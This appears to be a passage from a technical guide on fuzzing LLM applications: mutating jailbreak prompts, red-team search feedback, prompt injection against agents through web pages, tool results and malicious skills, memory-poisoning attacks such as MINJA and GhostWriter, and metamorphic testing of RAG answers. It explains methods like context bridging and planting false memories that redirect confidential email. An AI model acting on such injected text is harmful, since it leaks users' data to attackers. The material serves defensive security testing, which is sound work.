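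In a separate sample of 150 mutants, reviewers found that 89% preserved the intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. The gap arises because when a mutation makes a harmful request harmless, the model answers it, and the answer looks like a failure. Searching for failures therefore also selects for mutants that have lost their meaning. A fuzzer that returned those mutants to its pool would probably make the problem worse, since it would treat them as its best seeds.

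The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test by checking for refusals. The cases came from five of the seven mutators, but there were too few to rank the mutators.

### Which feedback helps the search

The simplest feedback is whether a mutant succeeded. This is of little use when nearly every attempt fails, because the fuzzer can't distinguish prompts that almost worked from those that had no chance. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) identifies this as a growing problem with well-defended models, which reject many mutants in the same way.

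Rewarding success alone can also make a search repetitive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another while the second learned to resist. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attack worked. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal, divided by the same average before training. After 24 updates, this ratio fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 in three separate runs, while the attacks became much more successful against the original defender.

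In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a short experiment would have missed the decline. Tava did not train an attacker with a reward for novelty, so the experiment does not show whether such a reward would have prevented the decline.

Software fuzzers have another source of feedback, called code coverage. They observe which parts of a program an input makes it execute and keep inputs that reach new parts. A language model runs much the same code for every prompt, so researchers have tried looking at its neurons instead. In the classic version, a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

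neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this measure and several relatives on older models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless random changes. Coverage was better at measuring variety, ranking more varied sets of inputs higher in 44 of 56 comparisons. So it is mainly a resource-intensive way to measure novelty.

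Coverage guidance helped the search a little. When Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 inputs for classification tasks by random mutation, 15.89% caused failures. Guidance from the weakest coverage measure raised this to 16.04%, which could easily be chance, and guidance from three measures together raised it to 20.45%. The team describes such signals as "weak but directionally correct". On text generation, calculating all three measures took more than two hours. Measuring coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an online service doesn't have.

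Combining several kinds of feedback looks more promising. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which a neural network interprets an input and a conventional program reasons about it. For example, the network reads handwritten digits and the program does the arithmetic. The fuzzer ranked mutants by five signals, including how close the system was to a wrong answer, how uncertain it was about the input and how new the mutant was. It found failures in 16.17% of its tries, compared with 6.06% for the best method that used only neural feedback and had the same number of tries. These systems differ a lot from chat assistants, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

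For the refund assistant, a sensible start is to score each output on a scale. An answer that repeats the policy might score 0, an offer to ask a manager for an exception 0.3, and a firm promise 1. The fuzzer can add a small bonus for prompts unlike those already in the pool. A RAG system also provides signals that a model on its own doesn't, such as which chunks the search returned and which tools the assistant called.

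### Evolutionary search against a fixed library

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested whether this kind of searching finds more than a good fixed list. The fixed list held 279 prompts from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research. The targets were three versions of a chatbot, one with basic instructions, one with hardened instructions, and one with both hardened instructions and retrieval.

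The evolutionary search began with ten prompts from the library. In each generation it scored every prompt's response, kept the best prompts and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to improve their weakest points. The score was a weighted sum:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a refusal | 30% |
| Signs of leaked information | 25% |
| Signs of compliance | 20% |
| Novelty | 10% |
| Matches with the tester's own patterns | 10% |
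| Length of the response | 5% |

A total of 0.85 counted as a breakthrough. The search reached a breakthrough in the third generation on the basic chatbot, the fifth on the hardened chatbot and the fourth on the chatbot with retrieval.

The detailed results for the three chatbots do not support Jannawar's conclusion that evolved prompts broke targets that had resisted the whole library. Of the 197 library prompts that applied to the hardened version, 34 had already succeeded and another 4 had possibly succeeded. The evolutionary results also come from a single run on each chatbot.

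The two methods also used different oracles. A language model judged the library's results, while the evolutionary score relied on keywords, patterns and word counts. A long, harmless explanation of what a system prompt is could score highly because it contains several of the suspicious phrases and no refusal. The score's novelty component compared the wording of responses rather than prompts, so it could reward a repeated attack if the response was worded differently.

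PromptFuzz gives better evidence that a search can beat defences that a fixed library of prompts can't, because Yu and colleagues used the same oracle throughout and reported results on defences that no seed had beaten. But their fuzzer had far more attempts than the 80 seeds. A fair comparison would give the search and the library the same number of requests and the same oracle, and would repeat the search several times.

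A fixed library still makes it easier to compare releases, and manual testing also remains useful. In Jannawar's comparison on the hardened chatbot, an hour of manual testing produced 16 successes and the automated suite produced 34, but one of the manual findings was new.

### Errors that distort the results

Fuzzers produce many near-duplicates, and counting each one as a separate finding makes a system look worse than it is. The 19 confirmed failures in LEST came from only 11 combinations of a model and a seed. Wen and colleagues' fuzzer found 2.7 times as many failures as the best neural method, but the ratio fell to about 1.9 once they grouped similar failures.

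The cut-off for "similar" greatly affects how many mutants remain. When Moshood and colleagues raised the minimum difference in wording between mutants from 0.2 to 0.6, the number that qualified fell from 11,081 to 205, and the number of seeds with any mutants left fell from 97 to 48. A tester should state the cut-off and report how many distinct seeds led to failures.

Wording is only one kind of variety. *ASPIRE* (2026) sorts confirmed failures by their consequence, the method of attack and the place where the attack entered. It then calculates the probability that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories. If pᵢ is the share of failures in category i, this probability, with replacement, is:

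1 − Σ pᵢ²

Suppose a fuzzer finds ten failures in the refund assistant: eight false promises, one leaked password and one insult. The index is 0.34. If the failures were split 4, 3 and 3, it would be 0.66. A low value may mean that the system has one main weakness, or that the fuzzer kept testing the first one it found.

A faulty oracle can overstate or understate success. Jannawar checked the language-model judge against human reviewers on 91 responses, and they agreed on 94.5%. The thesis reports that the judge never confused a success with a failure, but it lists two responses that the judge called successes and the reviewers called failures. It also lists two real successes that the judge marked only as possible.

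Reviewing every flagged response removes false alarms but does not reveal missed failures. Moshood and colleagues reviewed only flagged cases, so they could not estimate how many failures their classifiers had missed. A tester should also read a random sample of the responses that passed.

Flagged prompts also need rerunning. When Moshood and colleagues sent their flagged prompts four more times, the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliant. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this kind of repeatability, along with the number of unique confirmed failures and a false-positive rate estimated by experts.

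Finally, a fuzzer adapts its prompts to the model it is testing. Yu and colleagues tried attacks on GPT-3.5 that another method had optimised on four smaller open models. The best of these beat only 0.7% of the defences in one task and 3.3% in the other. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Open, Closed and Broken* that the rate at which reworded requests got past safety measures varied widely between models and between closely related keywords.

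Passing last year's mutated prompts is weak evidence that this year's model is secure. The tester should record the exact model version and system prompt with every run. When either changes, they can quickly rerun the confirmed failures, then start a new search from both the original seeds and the mutants that worked before, since a seed that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

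## Fuzzing through documents, tools and stored memory

A prompt fuzzer sends its test inputs directly to the system. Many attackers can't do that, so they leave text where the system will read it, such as a web page, an email or the notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. The same loop of seeds, mutators and oracles can test these routes, but here the system has to read the planted text before it can have any effect, and the failure may be an action rather than an answer.

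Actions matter most for agents, systems in which a language model chooses and calls tools, such as functions that search documents, send emails or run code. Suppose the refund assistant becomes an agent that can search the forum, look up orders and email customers. A forum post could lead it to email someone's order history to a stranger while it gives the customer a correct answer about refunds, and an oracle that checks only the answer would record a pass.

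Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, instead uses an oracle based on actions. Each test page contains a marked link or button that the browser assistant has no legitimate reason to click, and the attack counts as successful only if the assistant clicks it. This avoids false alarms when the assistant only quotes a malicious instruction, but it misses harm that involves no click, such as a false summary. A tester therefore needs a separate oracle for each kind of harm.

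### Searching with only success or failure

An outsider who attacks an agent may learn only whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether an email arrived. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer for this situation. Its seeds are templates from published attacks and other sources, with slots for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal. Its five mutators are much the same as PromptFuzz's, and it also favours prompts it has rarely tried.

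AgentVigil's main addition is its scoring method. It tests each prompt on a sample of tasks and adds the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded to a bonus for tasks on which no earlier prompt had succeeded. If two prompts each succeed on three tasks out of ten, but only one succeeds on a previously resistant task, that prompt scores higher. The bonus gives the fuzzer some guidance beyond success and failure, and makes the fuzzer less likely to keep succeeding on the same easy tasks.

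Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. Each setting has ordinary user tasks, injection tasks that represent an attacker's goals, and places such as emails and web pages where a fuzzer can insert text. A program checks whether the agent carried out the injection task. The agent normally reads the inserted text while doing the user's task, so the results don't show how often a real search would return it.

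AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of cases against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded in 63%, and the prompts it evolved over ten rounds succeeded in 71%. So about three quarters of the 33-point improvement came from better starting templates. When Wang and colleagues started AgentVigil from the handwritten attacks instead, it stopped improving after about four rounds.

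The evolved prompts also worked on tasks that the fuzzer had not used, succeeding 65% of the time compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. They transferred less reliably to other models. On the same unused tasks, they succeeded more often than the handwritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini (43% versus 28%), but less often on GPT-4o (19% versus 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% versus 8%). A tester who ran only the evolved prompts on Claude would have underestimated its vulnerability.

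On a second benchmark, for agents that shop and browse, handwritten attacks succeeded in 36% of cases and AgentVigil's starting templates in 54%. AgentVigil's final success rate is 70% in the paper's text but 60% in its tables, so the search added either 16 or 6 percentage points to the templates' rate.

### Using tool calls as feedback

A company testing its own agent can see more than success or failure. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a greybox fuzzer, which observes part of what happens inside the system. The fuzzer records the sequence of tool calls rather than code coverage. Code coverage is as uninformative for an agent as for a bare model, because the same surrounding code runs whether the model reads a file or overwrites one.

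It starts by adding a logging function to every tool. It then writes each injection task into a standard template, runs the user's task with this text in a tool result, and records which tools the agent called. After these first runs, it repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses a prompt from the pool and decides how many mutants to make from it. A prompt earns one mutant for causing a call to a new tool, one for a new transition between two tools and one for a new overall sequence.
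2. A language model rewrites the prompt. It sees the failed attempt, the resulting tool calls and the user's task or a guess at it, and it tries to make the injected task look like a necessary part of the user's task. Zhang, Kang and colleagues call this context bridging.
3. VeriGrey runs the agent again with the new text. If the injection task succeeds, VeriGrey saves the prompt as a finding. If the attack fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, the prompt joins the pool.

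The invented example below shows how the budget works for the refund assistant. Until now, it has answered every question with a single forum search.

| Tool calls, in order of testing | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Mutants earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, order lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Search, order lookup, search | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Search, order lookup, search, order lookup | No | No | Yes | 1 |
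| Search, order lookup | No | No | No | 0 |

None of these runs is a failure, since looking up an order may be harmless. But a post that gets the assistant to open order records is closer to leaking them than one that has no effect. VeriGrey logs each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A tester who copies the method should decide whether different arguments make a sequence new. If they do, a slight change in a search phrase can make a routine run look interesting.

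#### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran VeriGrey and a black-box fuzzer on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks, with up to 100 agent runs for each. They report the share of injection tasks that succeeded at least once.

| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 | 29% |
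| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 | 21% |

The "33% additional efficacy" in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point gain for GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the three. In each test, the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so differences between models may reflect how well they write attacks as well as how well they resist them.

An injection task counts as successful in these figures if any one of many attempts works, so the figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Each user task came with about nine injection tasks, which allowed roughly 11 attempts at each injection task. If the attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of working, about 69% of the injection tasks would succeed at least once.

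AgentVigil's code was unavailable, so Zhang, Kang and colleagues compared against a black-box fuzzer they wrote themselves, inspired by AgentVigil. Their fuzzer kept every mutant and mutated each prompt once. It lacked both the tool-call feedback and the context bridging, so the 33-point gain combines the effects of the two.

The team removed each in turn and repeated the GPT-4.1 test to separate their effects. The rate fell from 70.7% to 59.6% without the feedback and to 44.0% without context bridging, so better rewriting mattered more overall than better feedback. (The paper gives the second drop as 25.8 points, but the difference between its reported rates is 26.7.) The feedback was most useful on the hardest injection tasks, where removing it halved the rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. Those tasks often need several tool calls, which makes partial progress easier to see.

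The choice of fuzzer can change how effective a defence appears. Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the model after every tool call, using a third of the benchmark. The defence cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tester using only the black-box fuzzer would have concluded that the defence stopped more than half of the attacks.

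#### Case studies on real agents

Zhang, Kang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on one bug-fixing task with ten injection tasks. VeriGrey succeeded at nine and the black-box fuzzer at six. VeriGrey did better on all three tasks where the results differed, but two equally good fuzzers would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time, so the sample is too small to settle which is better. The runs do show one way an attack can fail. In one task, the agent twice accepted the planted instructions but could not carry them out. Each attempt used a different command, and a later one worked.

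The second case study used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills", each a script with written instructions. The team chose ten malicious skills from a public archive. In their original form, only one of the ten made the assistant misbehave, whichever of the three models it used. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs per skill, all ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The study did not run another fuzzer on the same skills, so the results don't separate the effect of VeriGrey's feedback from the effect of having more attempts. Eight of the ten skills also had the same purpose, to install malicious software.

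### When correct memories are misused

Many agents save notes about past conversations and retrieve them later, much as a RAG system retrieves chunks. These agents can fail even if every note is true. They may miss a relevant note because the user worded the question differently, or rely on an old address after the user has given a new one. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for finding such failures.

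In each test, U-Fuzz changes either the question or the agent's memory, but not both. It can reword a question, which should leave the answer the same, or ask about a different stored fact, which should change the answer. It can also ask about something the memory doesn't contain, in which case the agent should decline to answer. To change the memory, it can update a fact, delete it or add something unrelated. U-Fuzz checks that each change is valid before it runs the test, without using the agent's response. It runs the original and changed versions on separate copies of the memory, because a test question may cause the agent to save something.

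Three signals tell U-Fuzz which tests to build on:

- Coverage is the share of the retrieved memories that no earlier test in the round had reached.
- Novelty is 1 if the search returned an ordered list that it had not returned before in the round, and 0 otherwise.
- Divergence measures how much the list changed when U-Fuzz reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Divergence is 1 minus a measure called rank-biased overlap, which gives extra weight to agreement near the top of the two lists. If A_d is the share of entries that the top *d* places of both lists have in common, and the search returns *k* entries, then with U-Fuzz's setting of p = 0.9:

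RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹A_d + pᵏA_k

The sum runs from d = 1 to k. When the search returns two entries, this simplifies to 0.1A₁ + 0.9A₂.

Suppose the refund assistant remembers five things about a customer: (1) refunds should go to the customer's Visa card, (2) the customer paid for a kettle by bank transfer, (3) the customer lives in Leeds, (4) the customer returned a lamp in March, and (5) the customer prefers email. The customer asks where a refund will go, and the search returns memories 1 and 2, in that order. U-Fuzz then tries four rewordings of the question:

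| Rewording | Memories returned | Coverage | Novelty | Divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Keep |
| B | 1, 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | Keep |
| C | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Discard |
| D | 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Keep |

U-Fuzz keeps a test if its coverage is above zero or its novelty is 1. It ranks the kept rewordings by the average of the three signals, which puts D first (1.00), then B (0.65) and A (0.37). Only D is certainly a failure, because the search missed the memory about the Visa card. The search still found it for A and B, so whether they fail depends on the assistant's answers. U-Fuzz records failures separately and does not use them to choose the next tests.

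Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems using two benchmarks of long conversations. On the first benchmark, with 8,000 runs, U-Fuzz found between 45 and 73 distinct failures in each system, while a fuzzer guided only by coverage found between 28 and 31. Both fuzzers reached about the same share of the stored memories, so high coverage alone is weak evidence that an agent uses its memories correctly. Each memory needs testing with several questions and after several kinds of change.

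Changing the questions found more failures than changing the memory in three of the systems, but changing the memory found more in Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of connected items. Changing both found the most failures in every system. U-Fuzz still outperformed two simpler fuzzers when the researchers hid the retrieved memories from it and had it look for unfamiliar answers instead. It could then detect a wrong answer but not determine whether retrieval or the model had caused it.

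### Poisoning memory through ordinary use

An attacker can also try to plant a false memory, which is the lasting effect the companies behind Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" examples wanted. In earlier research, attackers often wrote to the memory store directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user could plant false memories by asking questions, provided that all users share one memory. They call the attack MINJA.

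The tested agents save past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and retrieve similar ones as examples. In one test, the attacker wanted a medical agent to answer questions about one patient using another patient's data. The attacker asked about the first patient and added a plausible reason to consult the second patient's record. The agent repeated this reason in its own reasoning and saved it to memory. The attacker then asked more questions with less and less of the added text. Eventually, the stored questions looked ordinary, but the stored reasoning still pointed to the wrong patient.

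Dong and colleagues found that an average of 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning (the injection rate), and an average of 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the same false reasoning (the attack success rate). The attack success rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

#### How much depends on an empty memory

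Those tests began with a memory that was empty or held four records. Other users then added 30 to 50 ordinary questions, none of which concerned the victim, so the memory held few relevant records besides the planted ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 in a further test, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the first set of medical records, but stayed above 80% on a second set and above 95% for the shopping agent.

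Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) that MINJA's high success rates depend on idealised conditions. They repeated the medical attack with six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the victim.

| Genuine records at the start | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
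|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The drop in the second row is large, but the attack was weaker than MINJA. Sunil and colleagues used two malicious questions in the first two rows and four in the others, while Dong and colleagues used 15 in their medical tests. The experiment covered only one pair of patients and one final question, with 50 wordings of the attack. The agent compared questions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, which favours records that contain the victim's patient number and nothing unexpected. A search based on embeddings might rank the records differently.

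Genuine records close to the victim's question protected the agent in these experiments. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their results support this only when enough genuine records are close to the question. A large memory may contain few of those for a new patient or an unusual question. Retrieving more records also weakened the protection. With six genuine records and four planted ones, retrieving ten can return the entire memory, including every planted record.

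In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) instead object that MINJA's attacker needs to talk to the agent, which a stranger can't normally do with someone else's personal assistant. They tested GhostWriter, an attack that arrives in emails and calendar invitations. Before each attack, the assistant's memory held a simulated working week of messages and meetings. A typical attack message might claim that a colleague's email address had changed, so that the assistant would later send confidential mail to the attacker.

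Across five memory systems and four models, the assistant stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and the content later changed its behaviour about 60% of the time. The lowest rate for any combination was 28%. Having genuine content in memory is therefore not enough protection. One likely reason is that an assistant is supposed to replace an old address when a new one arrives, so it favours what looks like an update over the genuine record. But the attacker also had an advantage in these tests, because the user's later request was the kind that the message had targeted.

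Attacks written for immediate effect are poor seeds for memory tests. When Torres and colleagues planted a standard injection text from AgentDojo, the assistants stored it about as often, but it affected later requests at most 17% of the time. The text had little in common with those requests, so the search rarely returned it. A memory test needs seeds that resemble later requests and should record storage, retrieval and effect separately.

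### Choosing the feedback

The best feedback depends on what the tester can observe.

| What the tester can observe | Useful feedback | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the attack worked | Success rate, with a bonus for newly beaten tasks | Why an attempt failed |
| The agent's answers | Answers unlike earlier ones | Whether the search or the model failed |
| The tool calls | New tools, transitions and sequences | Effects that involve no tool |
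| The retrieved entries and their order | Coverage, novelty and divergence | What the agent does with the entries |
| The tools' source code | Paths from untrusted text to dangerous operations | Whether the model will follow a path |

Feedback can also fall between a bare success signal and a full log. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to label the outcome of each attempt and describe what the agent did. A language model then rewrites the attack using the whole history. For the refund assistant, the labels could be "did not open the post", "ignored the instruction" and "tried to send the email but failed". Each calls for a different change, and only the first is a retrieval problem.

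Source code is most useful when doing damage requires several tools. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, searched the code of 20 open-source agents for operations such as running commands, then worked backwards to find tools that could pass outside text to them. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool by itself would have missed them. The agents often chose tools other than the intended ones, and the first prompts made them follow only 27% of the paths found in the code. This rose to 95% after the fuzzer compared each run with the intended path and repaired the prompt.

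A company that owns its agent can usually log both retrieval and tool calls, and should use both logs. If a planted post never appears among the retrieved chunks, the fuzzer should change the wording that affects the search. If the post appears but the tool calls stay the same, the fuzzer should change the part that addresses the model. For a memory test, the tester should plant the content in one conversation, ask an ordinary question in a new one, and restore a clean copy of the memory before the next attempt. Otherwise, a success may come from content left over from an earlier test.

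## Testing how retrieved documents change the answer

Retrieved documents can also cause wrong answers when nobody is attacking the system. Companies revise policies, add help pages and delete old PDFs, and the assistant's answers should keep up. A tester can check four expectations:

- If a relevant fact changes in the documents, the answer should change to match.
- If something irrelevant changes, the answer should stay the same.
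- If the documents no longer contain the answer, the assistant should admit that it doesn't know.
- If the documents contradict one another, the assistant should report the conflict.

Each of these is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how an output should respond to a known change in the input. If S(q, D) is the system's answer to question q from corpus D, and D′ is the altered corpus, the first two relations are:

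relevant change: S(q, D′) ≠ S(q, D), and the new answer matches the new fact

irrelevant change: S(q, D′) ≈ S(q, D)

Here ≈ means the two answers have the same meaning. The tester compares them with each other, so nobody has to write a reference answer for every question.

### Eleven changes and their expected effects

Kim and colleagues built a testing framework on relations like these and sorted the faults it tests for into three classes. The first is noise sensitivity, where the model treats irrelevant text as evidence, mishandles a contradiction or makes errors because of typos. The second is format intolerance, where the model fails when code or garbled text interrupts the prose. The third is architectural brittleness, where the answer depends on technical settings, such as where one chunk ends and the next begins.

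Eleven mutation operators each make one kind of change. Eight of them work at two points, before chunking and after retrieval.

| Operator | Change | Fault class | Where it applies | Intended relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic noise | Adds sentences on unrelated subjects | Noise | Both points | Same answer |
| Supportive noise | Adds filler that sounds relevant but contains no facts | Noise | Both points | Same answer |
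| Counterfactual noise | Adds a plausible statement that contradicts the original fact | Noise | Both points | Answer reflects the new statement or the conflict |
| Orthographic noise | Adds typos, with an error rate of 1% of characters | Noise | Both points | Same answer |
| Datatype noise | Adds code, web addresses or structured data | Format | Both points | Same answer |
| Illegal sentence noise | Adds strings of random words | Format | Both points | Same answer |
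| Chunk merge | Joins neighbouring chunks | Brittleness | Before chunking | Same answer |
| Chunk split | Cuts chunks in two | Brittleness | Both points | Same answer |
| Chunk shift | Moves the chunk boundaries | Brittleness | Both points | Same answer |
| Embedding model swap | Replaces the embedding model | Brittleness | Before chunking | Same answer |
| Top-*k* change | Returns three chunks instead of one | Brittleness | Before chunking | Same answer |

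The last column gives only the intended relation, because a change can have unintended effects. For example, a typo can alter the evidence by turning "30 days" into "80 days". A language model therefore checks whether each change preserved the evidence needed to answer the question, then applies the matching relation.

Two of the four expectations need stricter tests than these operators provide. None of the operators deletes evidence, so testers must add their own test of whether the assistant admits ignorance. The rule for contradictions is also loose. The judge accepts an answer that mentions the conflict or silently adopts the new statement, and it passes "I don't know" whenever the evidence has changed. Kim and colleagues count it as a fault when the system ignores a contradiction about a yoga studio, but they also list as an unrepaired fault a case in which the model adopted a contradiction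 about an app. A tester should decide in advance which of these responses counts as a pass.

### What the framework found

Kim and colleagues used five datasets. Four contain questions about financial documents, and the fifth, RepLiQA, contains invented documents that no model could have memorised. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them in all ten trials. They drew 300 of these questions from each dataset and made 19 altered versions of each case, or 28,500 in total. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the search normally returned a single chunk.

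On average, between 4.9% and 10.2% of the altered cases violated their relation, depending on the dataset and where the change was made. Contradictions caused the most violations in every dataset, up to 27.6%. Moving chunk boundaries could also change the answer. In one RepLiQA case, the system correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle in marathon training was a minor ankle sprain. After the boundaries moved, it retrieved another passage and instead answered that it was fitting training around a full-time job.

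Some of the violations may have little to do with the changes. On RepLiQA, seven very different changes made after retrieval, from typos to unrelated sentences, all had violation rates between 8.3% and 9.7%. A control run with unaltered documents would show how often the answer or the judge's verdict varies when nothing has been changed.

The framework also has to recognise failures reliably. Kim and colleagues compared its verdicts with the known correct answers and did the same for RAGAS, a popular set of metrics that score one answer and its retrieved chunks. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real failures) with recall (the share of real failures that get flagged):

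F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On RepLiQA, the framework had a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.894, for an F1 of 0.927. The best RAGAS metric reached 0.570. The framework scored 1.000 on the financial datasets, but this was inevitable because the framework and the check on it compared the same numbers in the same way.

The RepLiQA comparison also overstates how well the framework detects wrong answers. Every original answer was correct, so a changed answer was nearly always wrong. On a live system, the original answer may already be wrong, and it passes the test if it stays wrong after an irrelevant change. A tester still needs some questions with known answers to catch these errors.

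Finally, the team tried to repair the faults by retrieving more chunks, adding a reranker or upgrading the model to GPT-5.4. For 43.1% of the faults, at least one of these changes worked. The rate was between 47% and 63% on the financial datasets but only 10.2% on RepLiQA. Retrieving five chunks repaired about a third of the faults that arose before chunking. Many systems already retrieve more than one chunk, so they would gain less from this change.

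### Separating retriever faults from generator faults

If a change made after retrieval causes failures, the generator (the language model that writes the answer) is at fault. If a change causes failures only when the tester makes it before chunking, the search is the more likely cause. In one of Kim and colleagues' financial datasets, splitting chunks before indexing caused violations in 14.7% of cases, compared with only 2.0% when they were split after retrieval, which suggests that the search was at fault.

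The tester has to compare results question by question, because similar failure rates can come from different faults. In the same dataset, contradictions caused violations in 27.6% of cases when inserted before chunking and 27.0% when inserted after retrieval. Roughly 80 questions failed at each point, but only about 24 failed at both, or 17% of those that failed at either. The tester should also insert the same text at both points. Kim and colleagues often used different amounts, for example adding unrelated sentences equal to a fifth of the document before chunking but only one sentence per chunk after retrieval.

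Logs give more direct evidence. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, present RAGLog, a tool that follows the needed information through the pipeline. For the refund question, the log could show any of the following:

| Refund clause in the search results | Refund clause in the prompt | Answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Wrong, or "I don't know" | Search, or an earlier step such as question rewriting |
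| Yes | No | Wrong, or "I don't know" | Reranker |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong, or "I don't know" | Generator |
| No | No | Right | Search, hidden by the model's own knowledge or a guess |

Cases like the one in the last row are common. Naveed and colleagues put 300 questions to each of five open-source RAG systems (1,500 runs) and had language models label each stage as sound or faulty. They found a fault in 551 runs (37%), and 202 of those still produced a correct answer. In one of their examples, an assistant correctly explains what GDPR stands for, although the search missed the section that defines it. The same search fault would produce a wrong answer if the question were about the company's own procedures.

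Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault before the generator, so a team that changed the model after every wrong answer would often be fixing the wrong component.

A fault introduced at one stage can also disappear at a later one. The researchers introduced 634 faults, each into a single stage, but their judges could confirm a fault at the intended stage in only 345 runs. For example, a reranker may move the right chunk down the list without removing it from the prompt. A tester should therefore check that a change took effect before concluding that the system withstood it.

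RAGLog found 78% of the naturally occurring faults, and 68% of its flags were correct. Each run costs about half a cent and takes about five seconds. RAGLog is better suited to an initial sorting of failures than to a final judgment.

### Four tests of the refund policy

The refund assistant's policy allows 30 days. On the isolated copy of the system, a tester could apply the four expectations like this:

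| Change | Correct response | Typical failure | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 30 days to 60 in the policy | "60 days" | "30 days" | An old chunk in the store, another copy of the old rule, or a model that ignores the new text |
| Add a page about delivery times | "30 days" | Another number, or "I don't know" | The new page pushed the policy out of the top *k* or distracted the model |
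| Remove the policy | The assistant says it can't find the refund period | "30 days" | A leftover chunk, another copy, or a guess |
| Add a second, undated policy that allows 60 days | The assistant reports both periods | Either period alone | The search returned one version, or the model picked one |

In the first test, the tester has to update every document that states the period. If a help-centre article still gives 30 days, the documents conflict and "60 days" is no longer clearly the right answer. "I don't know" should count as a failure in this test, unlike in Kim and colleagues' scoring, because the new policy contains the answer.

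The irrelevant page should be similar enough to the policy that the retriever might return it. A page about company history will rarely reach the top *k*, so passing a test that uses one shows little. A page saying that orders can take up to 10 days to arrive uses similar words to the policy and contains a number that the model could mistakenly put in its answer.

After the tester removes the policy, the model may still guess "30 days" because that is a common refund period. The tester can repeat the test with a starting policy of 37 days. If the assistant still answers "37 days" after the policy is removed, a copy of the text remains somewhere in the system. If it answers "30 days", it is probably guessing.

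A contradiction between two versions of a policy needs testing in both the model and the search. Giving both versions directly to the model shows whether it reports the conflict. Adding the second version to the store shows whether the search returns both, since the model can't detect the conflict if it receives only one. If the policies are dated, the answer should normally follow the newer one, although an attacker can put a recent date on a planted policy.

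### Questions the documents cannot answer

Deleting a document is one way to create an unanswerable question. Another is to write questions about things the corpus never covered. Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-TESTER*, automated this along with the rest of the test. Their tool generates three kinds of question from a document:

- Questions about its hardest passages, which the tool finds with a standard readability formula.
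- Questions it cannot answer, which a language model invents or the tool writes from a different document.
- Questions about passages that the other two kinds have not used, so that the test covers more of the document.

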